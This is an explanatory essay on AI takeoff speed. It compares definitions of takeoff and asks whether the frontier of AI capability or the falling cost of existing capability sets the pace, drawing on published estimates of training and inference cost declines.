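# Whether AI takeoff speed is set by the leading or the trailing edge of capability

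## What do "takeoff speed", "leading edge" and "trailing edge" mean?

AI "takeoff" is the period in which AI passes from below human ability to far above it, or in which its effect on the world rises steeply. Takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. Forecasters distinguish it from "timelines", the number of years until advanced AI arrives. In CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, takeoff speed is about whether the abilities and effects of transformative AI, once it arrives, grow gradually over years or explosively over days or weeks.

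The leading edge of AI progress is the best performance anyone can get, and the trailing edge is the price of a level of performance someone has already reached. The two can move at very different rates, and it isn't obvious which would set the pace once AI is near human level.

### The two edges

Results on a puzzle test called ARC-AGI-1 illustrate both edges. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3-preview set the record. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the announcement from ARC Prize, which runs the test, called the result a genuine breakthrough but acknowledged that it made no economic sense yet. A person would solve a task for about $5, while o3-preview cost $27 a task in its cheaper mode. Eleven months later,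 a forum analysis, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 75%, the same score it gave for o3-preview's cheaper mode, for $0.49 a task, about a tenth of the human price.

The price of a 75% score fell 55-fold if o3-preview's cost was $27 a task, ARC Prize's figure, or 400-fold if it was $200, the figure in the forum analysis. Either way, a 75% score became cheap in under a year. In a costlier setting, o3-preview scored 88%, at more than $1,000 a task according to the forum analysis.

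The leading edge, or frontier, is the highest capability that any developer can reach at a given time. On these puzzles, o3-preview set the leading edge in December 2024. The trailing edge is the lowest cost at which a buyer can get an existing capability. For the 75% level, it was 49 cents or less in November 2025. Neither term is settled, and researchers more often speak of frontier progress and catch-up progress.

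The trailing edge has a separate price for every level of capability. The same forum analysis gives Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that computes for longer, a score of 87.5% at a presumed $44 a task. Raising the score from 75% to 87.5% thus multiplies the price by ninety. The price of matching o3-preview's best result had fallen a long way, but it was still about nine times what a person would charge. Saying that AI has become cheap therefore means little without specifying which AI and which task.

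A puzzle score is also a weak measure of ability. Two systems with the same ARC-AGI-1 score may differ widely at other work, and developers can tune a system to a test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how a company named Poetiq reached 75% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 by adjusting the prompts and code around an OpenAI model. It also reports one observer's objection that the method is specific to the benchmark and may not transfer. The price of matching o3-preview's 75% on ARC-AGI-1 certainly fell sharply, but the price of matching everything o3-preview could do may have fallen less.

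### Three costs of replication

Suppose somebody builds human-level software, meaning an AI system that does some kind of cognitive work as well as a skilled person. There are three quite different answers to what it would cost to replicate this software, and people arguing about takeoff often shift from one to another.

The cheapest kind of replication is copying the files. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and copying them costs almost nothing. Most people can't do so because many leading developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run it. The low cost of copying matters most for how soon others can match a leader, because one publication or theft of the weights would give the full capability to whoever has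 enough computers.

A copied model still needs a computer to run it. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and the computation it takes is inference compute. All the ARC-AGI prices above are inference prices. Nobody knows the price for human-level software, but Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a rough yardstick in a footnote to his *Takeoff speeds report*. An A100, a widely used AI chip, rented for about $1 an hour and performed about 10^14 operations a second. A standard middling estimate for the human brain is 10^15, so ten chips would match a brain for $10 an hour, though Davidson has doubts about whether the comparison is meaningful. He adds that demand could push chip prices back up once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, and that chip supply would then limit how many copies could run. The cost of inference determines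 whether firms would use the software in place of people, how many automated researchers an AI company could run, and whether human-level software could cause a sudden surge when it arrives by running on computers that already exist (an "overhang").

Somebody who cannot get the files has to create an equal system afresh. That means training: passing enormous amounts of data through a model and adjusting its parameters until its outputs improve. The bill covers training compute, data and skilled staff. It also shrinks over time, because researchers find algorithms that need less computation for the same result. To keep track of this, forecasters use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates the idea by supposing that one operation with 2025 software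 is worth ten with 2020 software. His formula for the largest training run is

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

If software becomes ten times as efficient and chips give twice the computation per dollar, the same budget buys twenty times the effective compute. A developer can use that gain to get an existing capability for less money (the access effect) or more capability for the same money (the performance effect). The formula can understate a newcomer's costs because it leaves out data and training environments, an omission Davidson lists among the limitations of his framework.

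The cost of creating a model determines how quickly rivals without its files catch up. It also determines how quickly the frontier advances, but the leader pays it before anyone has shown that such a model can be built.

### Definitions of takeoff

The oldest of the definitions in wide use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It runs a clock from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, gives Bostrom's categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, sets out the equation behind them:

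rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much the system resists that effort. Bostrom's definition of takeoff doesn't include price, so takeoff would be complete once a single machine became superintelligent, however much it cost. Cheap copies could still cause a faster takeoff, because copies that work on AI research add to optimization power.

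Even writers who share this picture use the labels differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count a takeoff of months as fast, while Bostrom would call it moderate. They also mention a second possible endpoint in a parenthesis, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work, which is very different from one machine outthinking everybody.

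Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth. His 2018 test counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.) Kokotajlo checked whether growth had ever accelerated too sharply to count as slow in this sense, and found two apparent cases, neither in the last five thousand years. World output doubled in the thousand years after 4000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand years. A similar acceleration probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, but records from that period are sparse.

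Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* expresses the same test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and 2 or less slow. In the historical series he uses, no doubling since 1100 has had a ratio above 3.

Davidson prefers a third definition for his own forecasts, and it is the most useful one here. It measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that the changes to workflows would pay for themselves and that organisations could make them within a year if they made it a priority. The 20% threshold is arbitrary, but Davidson thinks 5% is too low, because one isolated success such as self-driving cars might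 reach it, and 50% is too high, because AI might be transforming the world by then. He estimates that the first 20% of tasks is worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and half of it goes to labour.

Davidson distinguishes between AI being able to perform a task and AI having automated it. If an AI could do half of all cognitive tasks, but the world had only enough computing power to run one copy, it could perform 50% of tasks and would have automated practically none of them. Similarly, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only when it can write more than a billion equally good ones a day. Each of Davidson's milestones therefore has two conditions, and the one met later sets the date. Some system must be able to do the work, which depends on the leading edge, and there must be enough copies to replace everyone who does it now,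 which depends on the trailing edge and the supply of chips.

Davidson expects the gap between them to be small. He assumes that enough copies will follow soon after the ability, which he considers an acceptable simplification, and because of the $10 brain he thinks AI will undercut people as soon as it can do their work. He allows that a new ability might be very expensive at first, and says the date to watch would then be when automation becomes profitable. This happened on a small scale with the grid puzzles. In December 2024 a machine could score 75% on them at five or more times the human price, and within a year that score cost a tenth of what a person would charge. It is much less certain that AI's price for demanding professional work would fall as quickly.

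Definitions of later milestones also include the number of AI systems and their cost. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts its simulation at AI that can replace each human researcher in an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 researchers' worth of thinking for every person. A company that could afford only one such system would not have reached this milestone. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* measures from a "superhuman coder" to "wildly superhuman" capabilities, and the coder must be better than human engineers as well as much faster and cheaper.

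Authors measure takeoff over different intervals, so readers need to check which one an author means. Davidson says he is not using Bostrom's interval, because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about the period *before* human level, when AI is already hugely consequential. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND survey that language models drafted and the human authors checked, describes Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level to substantially superhuman AI. A reader who relied on that description would apply his median of about three years to the wrong period.

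### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Bostrom's clock measures capability takeoff speed, which is how fast AI itself improves as it approaches and passes human level. Christiano's test measures impact takeoff speed, which is how fast AI's effect on the world grows over the same period. A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but the *Takeoff speeds report* points out that either can be fast while the other is slow.

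AI capability could advance quickly while its impact arrives slowly. AI might pass human level while regulation and safety worries keep it out of most workplaces, and those barriers might then take several decades to come down. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board), goes further and argues that AGI would have no immediate impact on the world. It notes that prominent commentators, including the economist Tyler Cowen, had already hailed OpenAI's o3 as AGI. If they were right, AGI arrived without changing the economy much. Sarma and colleagues cite some historical support for a long delay, in research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. They also warn against relying on that example, because software spreads through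 the cloud almost at once and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

The reverse case, slow capability with fast impact, can follow from arithmetic alone. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. While the AI part is tiny, even rapid growth in it barely changes the total. Suppose the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year and the AI part, starting from almost nothing, triples every year. By the time total output first begins to double within a single year, it has already more than doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. If the AI part instead quadruples every year, total output at the same point has risen by only about two thirds over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. In both cases the AI part grows at a constant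 rate, and total output speeds up suddenly because the AI part has become large enough to affect it noticeably.

For this reason, some writers want to drop the economic test. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests instead measuring the time from AI that triples the available research labour to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete, and calling takeoffs "long" or "short". It also separates duration from smoothness, since a takeoff driven purely by scaling up could be perfectly smooth but very short.

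There are two pure positions to test. The first is that the frontier sets the speed of takeoff. On this view, the date when some system can first do a thing matters most, because the price will fall soon afterwards. The second is that the falling cost of a fixed level of ability sets the speed. On this view, a first human-level system that costs more than the people it might replace changes little, and the world transforms only as fast as such systems become cheap enough to run by the million. The positions differ most if the best AI stops improving just as it reaches human level. Takeoff would then stall on the first view, but most of it would still be to come on the second.

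## How are the two costs linked?

Much of what makes an existing capability cheaper also raises the best capability anyone can reach, because a developer can use a gain in efficiency either to cut costs or to build a better model. The leading and trailing edges diverge only when something moves one and not the other.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the link into one formula:

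p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here i is what a developer spends on training compute, in dollars. Hardware price-performance, f_h, turns dollars into a number of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns operations into p, the performance of the finished model. Performance means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text. Capability means the problems a model can solve in the real world, and it may jump while performance rises slowly. This setup also assumes that the developer has enough data.

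The access and performance effects both follow from this formula, and they are the same shift of the curve on a graph of performance against spending. Cheaper chips and better algorithms move the whole curve up (the performance effect). If $10 million now buys more performance than it used to, some smaller sum must buy what $10 million used to buy, so the curve has also moved left (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

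Pilz and colleagues took both effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which worked them out for data instead of compute. Tucker and colleagues compare several ways efficiency might improve. An improvement might have the same effect as giving every developer a fixed amount of extra data, or it might multiply the data each developer already has. The difference matters for catching up. A million extra examples would greatly help a firm that has a thousand and hardly help one that has a billion, whereas multiplying everyone's data by ten leaves the ratio between the firms unchanged. Forecasters who use effective compute assume that efficiency improvements multiply what a developer already has.

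Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effect of repeated improvements by imagining three developers and an unnamed ability, Capability X, which a model gains once its performance passes some threshold. At the start, none of the three can afford a model that good. After the first round of improvements, the large compute investor, a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, crosses the threshold. The secondary actor, perhaps a firm building AI on a moderate budget, also has better models by then but crosses only after the second round. After the third round, even an individual or a small academic group can train a model with Capability X. The two bigger spenders are well past the threshold by that point, and the three developers still rank in the same order as at the start.

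This example has no dates or measured slopes, and it depends on the simplifying assumptions that each developer's budget stays constant, everyone benefits from every efficiency gain, and nobody can use a model that somebody else trained.

### A version with numbers

Some simple arithmetic shows how long the followers would have to wait. It is an illustration only, and the formulas in it do not come from Pilz and colleagues. Suppose that training a model of capability level L at time t costs

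C0 · exp(kL − gt).

C0 is the starting cost of level zero, k sets how much more each extra level costs, and g is the rate at which shared improvements in chips and algorithms cut the cost of every level. (Costs fall tenfold a year if g is ln 10, or about 2.3.) Suppose also that the leader's budget grows at rate b and it always trains the best model it can afford. The frontier is then the level whose cost equals the budget, and it rises by (g + b)/k levels a year, while the cost of any fixed level falls at rate g.

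If each level costs ten times as much as the one below and costs fall tenfold a year, a leader with a flat budget climbs one level a year. A leader with a growing budget climbs faster. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) estimate from training runs between 2010 and 2022 that the biggest spenders increased their spending about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the leader would climb about 1.55 levels a year.

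Now take a follower whose budget is R times smaller than the leader's and grows at rate b'. The leader's present level costs R times what the follower can spend. That cost falls at rate g while the follower's budget grows at b', so the follower reaches the level after

ln R / (g + b') years.

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget and no budget growth waits 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year, 2.0 years if they fall tenfold and 1.1 years if they fall 60-fold. Doubling its budget every year would cut the 4.2 years to 2.6. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of R, a follower with a thousandth of the leader's budget waits only 50% longer than one with a hundredth.

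The leader's growth rate, b, doesn't appear in the formula because the target is a level the leader has already reached. By the time the follower gets there, the leader has moved on. In the tenfold case, the follower starts two levels behind. If its budget stays flat while the leader's grows 3.6-fold a year, after a year it is about 2.55 levels behind and would need another 2.55 years to reach the level the leader has by then. Faster shared progress doesn't narrow the gap in levels. If costs fell 60-fold a year, the follower would still start two levels behind but would make them up in 1.1 years instead of two.

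All of this applies to a follower that trains its own model. A user who only wants to run a model can catch up faster, if the developer makes it available. Gundlach and colleagues reason that the cost of running a model depends mainly on its size, so a tenfold cut in running costs lets a user run a model ten times as large. Training that larger model takes about a hundred times the compute, because developers also train larger models on more data. In their simulation, a user with a fixed budget per word can soon run the leader's best model, then stops gaining because there is no better model to run.

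### What moves each edge

Shared efficiency gains, the g in the arithmetic, move both edges, so a rapid fall in the price of existing capability is partly evidence that the frontier is rising rapidly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give some idea of how large the shared part is. They combined 38 tests into a single capability scale covering 179 models and found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as in the illustration. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better software alone would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, slightly more than half of the frontier's progress came from gains that also cut the cost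 of existing capability.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute much more of the frontier's rise to compute. They analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The best score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 on a log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Extra compute accounts for 2.9, more than the whole gain, while shared progress adds 0.7 and company techniques add 0.3. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which subtracts 1.3. Yet shared progress and company techniques together made up for a 50-fold cut in compute for the smallest models that could reach a fixed, low score.

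The two results are closer than they look. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which use extra computation to work through a problem before answering. They report that including the few in their data makes frontier progress appear less dependent on scale. They also count all additional operations as scaling, although some came from cheaper chips, which benefit everyone. Still, their figures are a good reason not to infer the speed of frontier progress from falling prices alone.

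In the arithmetic, leaders' spending (b) raises the best capability level anyone can afford but doesn't change the cost of any fixed level. In practice, it also helps lower that cost, because big budgets pay for researchers who find efficiency gains, and some of those gains later reach everyone else.

Copying, by contrast, includes the publication or theft of model weights and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Copying makes an existing capability cheaper to obtain but doesn't produce one that nobody had before. The research group Epoch AI makes this point about distillation in an essay on software progress. If copying causes most of a fall in price, the fall is poor evidence that the frontier is moving fast, and the follower's real delay is shorter than the formula suggests.

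The case that best separates the two views of takeoff is one where the best AI stalls at human level while prices keep falling. In the simple arithmetic, shared efficiency gains alone can't produce this case, because the frontier would keep rising at g/k even if the leader's spending stopped growing. This case would require either that copying drive the fall in prices or that further efficiency gains stop adding much capability.

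### Where the arithmetic fails

Leaders don't share everything they learn. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If secrecy meant that costs fell only threefold a year for the follower and tenfold for the leader, a follower with a hundredth of the budget would wait 4.2 years instead of 2.0. A secret technique that the leader already uses has the same effect as a larger R. Mertens and colleagues find that some developers need up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. If costs fell tenfold a year, a 61-fold disadvantage would add about 1.8 years to the follower's wait. But differences that large appear among smaller models, and companies' own techniques contributed little to the rise in the best scores, so secrecy may protect a leader at the frontier less than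 the 61-fold figure suggests.

Even a published idea can favour the leader, because some gains appear only at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that this is true of much of the measured progress in algorithms. Such an idea makes the curve of capability against compute steeper instead of just moving it left, so it helps a developer with a bigger budget more.

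Performance ceilings favour followers over leaders. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so later gains in efficiency gave the leaders in that field almost nothing, while everyone else could still catch up. Pilz and colleagues also describe practical ceilings, where a model keeps improving but the improvement is of no use. For example, an application that recognises a short list of spoken commands gains nothing from recognising rare words more accurately.

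Gundlach and colleagues compared two developers in a case where there is a ceiling on capability. One spends $1,000 on training every year, and the other starts at $1,000 and raises its spending 3.6-fold annually. The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which can't fall below a certain floor however much compute is used. The gap in loss widens at first, peaks after a little over three years, and then shrinks towards zero as both developers approach the floor. With an older estimate of how quickly compute reduces loss, the gap peaks after about ten years. So even with a ceiling, the leader's advantage can grow for years before others start to catch up.

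Whether there is a ceiling depends on the measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers. Without a maximum, it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extraordinarily slow. The levels in the illustration rise with the logarithm of compute, so that gap never closes. For the same ability, the gap can close on one measure and persist on another. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers using AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes each time, so cheap models eventually become as good as expensive ones for that engineer. The other wants the agent to complete the longest task it can with a tolerable risk of failure, so bigger models stay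 ahead.

Small differences near a ceiling can also be worth a lot. Tucker and colleagues point out that an AI that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, or about two years of progress for a developer on a flat budget if costs fall tenfold a year. Pilz and colleagues expect even a marginal lead to stay valuable in work such as trading or litigation, where the point is to beat an opponent.

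Finally, k may not be constant. Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into a smaller and a larger half, and found that ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.10 in the smaller half but only 0.47 in the larger. Each half has just 61 models, so the figures are rough, but each further step up seems to take more compute than the last. Ho and colleagues also found that k varies between families of models. The same multiplication of compute added about 40% less capability in Meta's Llama 3.1 family than in Llama 2, and they aren't sure why. A rising k slows the frontier without lengthening the follower's delay, since k does not appear in the formula for the delay. If k rose steeply around human level, the best AI would barely improve while human-level AI kept getting cheaper at the old rate.

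## How fast does the cost of an existing capability fall?

Estimates of how fast the trailing edge moves range from less than twofold a year to 60-fold, partly because some researchers measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one. The two costs can move in opposite directions. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI, compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer model scored higher and took about a tenth of the computation to train, but it cost more to run because it used many more tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer at a similar price per token.

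### The cost of training

The first well-known measurement came from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked the computation needed to train a classifier as good as AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012. Pilz and colleagues report that this amount had fallen by 97.7% by 2019, or about 44-fold over seven years, which is 1.7-fold a year.

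For language models, the usual baseline is that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls threefold a year. This estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how the performance of language models from 2012 to 2023 depended on their size, training data and date. It covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later stages that turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Epoch AI's essay on software progress gives a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for this estimate, after an update to the data.

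*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 study that put 38 tests on one scale, gives a central estimate of sixfold a year. The study first estimated how much capability a model gains from extra compute, then attributed the remaining gains to software. The first step relies on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama, and the result ranges from twofold to 50-fold depending on the generation used. Two other methods in the study give tenfold and 20-fold.

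The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on some of these estimates, acknowledges that one of them treated every company's software as equally good at any given date. Some companies clearly have better methods than others. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

MIRI's method is the simplest. Its author took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each score threshold, he listed the models that had reached it in order of release and kept only those that used less training compute than any before them. He then fitted a straight line to these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, to get the yearly fall for that threshold. At 20 points, for example, eight models set successive records between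 March 2023 and July 2025, and the compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year. The median across thresholds is 16-fold. An average weighted toward the thresholds he trusts more is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

Much of the gap between 16 and 60 comes from a single threshold, 45 points, where the line falls 30,000-fold a year. One pair of models makes the line steeper than it should be. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45 points, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached it with much less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Without Grok 3, the line still falls about 3,000-fold a year. Leaving out the 45-point threshold would lower the weighted average to about 25-fold.

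A critic objected in the online discussion that the results depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Many people believe their developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author reran the analysis without either model. The average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

Other objections were harder to answer. Developers increasingly tune their models to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a newer model can match an older one's score without matching its ability. The author accepted both points as important limitations. The critic also pointed out that newer models often reason at length before answering, so higher running costs offset some of what developers save on training. The author replied that reasoning is itself an algorithmic improvement, and that inference is usually cheap compared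 with what a malicious user could afford. This may be a good answer for someone worried about misuse, but the critic's argument is stronger for takeoff, because firms deciding whether to replace people with AI care about running costs.

Distillation complicates the figure too. *Rosetta Stone* tried to exclude distilled models, while MIRI included them because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. Including them makes sense for estimating a follower's costs, but less so for judging the frontier, which distillation doesn't advance. The compute savings can be large: DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

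The two sides made fairly similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 66 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations of training compute. MIRI's author predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth.

Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. It also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much compute to train but scores far lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That comparison implies a smaller gain of two- to fivefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) found that published estimates of efficiency progress still differed by an order of magnitude.

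A follower's delay varies less than these rates do. By the formula in the previous section, a follower on a flat budget would wait about four times as long if costs fell threefold a year as it would if they fell 60-fold.

### Gains that depend on scale

A tenfold gain every year implies a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this suspicious, because the two models' designs aren't different enough to explain it. Better data probably accounts for some of the gain. Developers used to train on raw web pages but now use carefully filtered text aimed at the tasks they care about, much of it written by other models.

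The other likely explanation is that a few old ideas save a larger share of compute as training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, led by Hans Gundlach, compared the LSTM, an older design, with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. At the 10^23 scale, the improvements work out to 2.23-fold a year.

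This is a very long extrapolation. The largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the scale the extrapolation reaches, and the experiments didn't test improvements in data or in the later stages of training. Scale can't explain all of the progress either, since Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, describes a similar pattern found by a University of Chicago team. The team added known improvements to a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and measured how much training compute each one saved. Three improvements that work at any size together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs and is now common in large models, saved no training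 compute at this size. Josephson puts the gain from the transformer itself at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. The team tested only one small model size, so its claim that the biggest gains grow with scale rests largely on a reading of earlier research.

If the claim is right, a single yearly efficiency figure is misleading at both the leading and the trailing edge. In the previous section's arithmetic, an idea that works better at scale lowers k, the extra cost of each further level, instead of raising g, the rate at which every level gets cheaper. Such an idea saves little on a modest model and a lot on a demanding one, so a rate measured on large models overstates how quickly modest capabilities become cheaper to train.

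At the frontier, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends partly on how fast leading companies increase their compute. Suppose a company trains a model ten times as large as its last one, and the transformer improves efficiency more at that scale. An analyst may record the extra gain as new algorithmic progress, although nobody has discovered anything. This part of the progress would stop if compute stopped growing, so a forecaster who treats efficiency as independent of compute will overestimate how fast the frontier would advance with fixed compute.

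### The price of running a model

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, defines "expenditure at a fixed score" as the least one would have to spend on a system to reach that score. This number is finite only if the system can reach the score.

Many published figures instead give the price per token of models that reach the score. Epoch AI reported that this price fell by more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) summarises the results as a yearly fall of between ninefold and 900-fold, depending on the score chosen. Epoch AI has since played down this analysis, which did not account for reasoning models. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) calls it unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the tests.

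*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly the cost of achieving a given test score fell, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It calculates the cost of running an entire test by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. The main results cover only "best-value" models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. In the table, 5.3 means that the cost falls to 1/5.3 of its previous level each year, and the brackets give 90% ranges.

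| Test | Best-value models | Best-value open-weight models | Same, without hardware gains | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | no estimate | no estimate | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The evidence is weakest for software engineering, the test closest to paid work, where the range includes no fall at all. The rate also varies widely between score levels. On the science test, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

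The open-weight results help separate costs from profits. A model's only seller can charge well above what the model costs to run, then cut the price when a rival appears. Anybody with the hardware can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. On the maths test, prices fell 11.7-fold a year among all best-value models but 4.7-fold among open-weight ones, which suggests that competition explains a good part of the difference.

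Cheaper hardware contributes relatively little. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year, and after removing that effect, they find that costs still fall about threefold a year. They attribute the remainder to algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. However, the Epoch AI page they cite for hardware is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", and a 30% improvement would lower costs by only 23%. Using 23% would raise the remainder from about 3.2-fold to about 3.5-fold.

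Zhu's more recent figures are much lower. The November 2026 version of the study combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from test scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (1.7-fold), with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. Sellers barely changed the prices of models already on the market, and the decline came from new models that were better at similar prices. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The price of a given level of capability didn't fall from January to July 2026.

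Zhu's index averages over the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the best-value models. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even the cheapest model of above-median capability became only 37% cheaper a year in Zhu's data. The choice of tests also has a big effect. Zhu found signs that six of the ten tests used to link older and newer models had leaked into training data. The yearly fall is between 40% and 59% with those tests and between 29% and 32% without them, depending on the statistical treatment. Removing those tests hardly changes how the models rank, but it does change the estimated distances between models, which the index depends on.

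The price of a completed task is the number that matters most for replacing human work, and Zhu's estimate of how it changes depends on the time window. An index starting in April 2025 rises by 36% a year, one starting in September 2025 more than doubles each year, and one starting in March 2026 falls by 38%. The uncertainty range of each index includes zero change. The main problem is that the data source counted each model's tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply that count to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the first version of the study.

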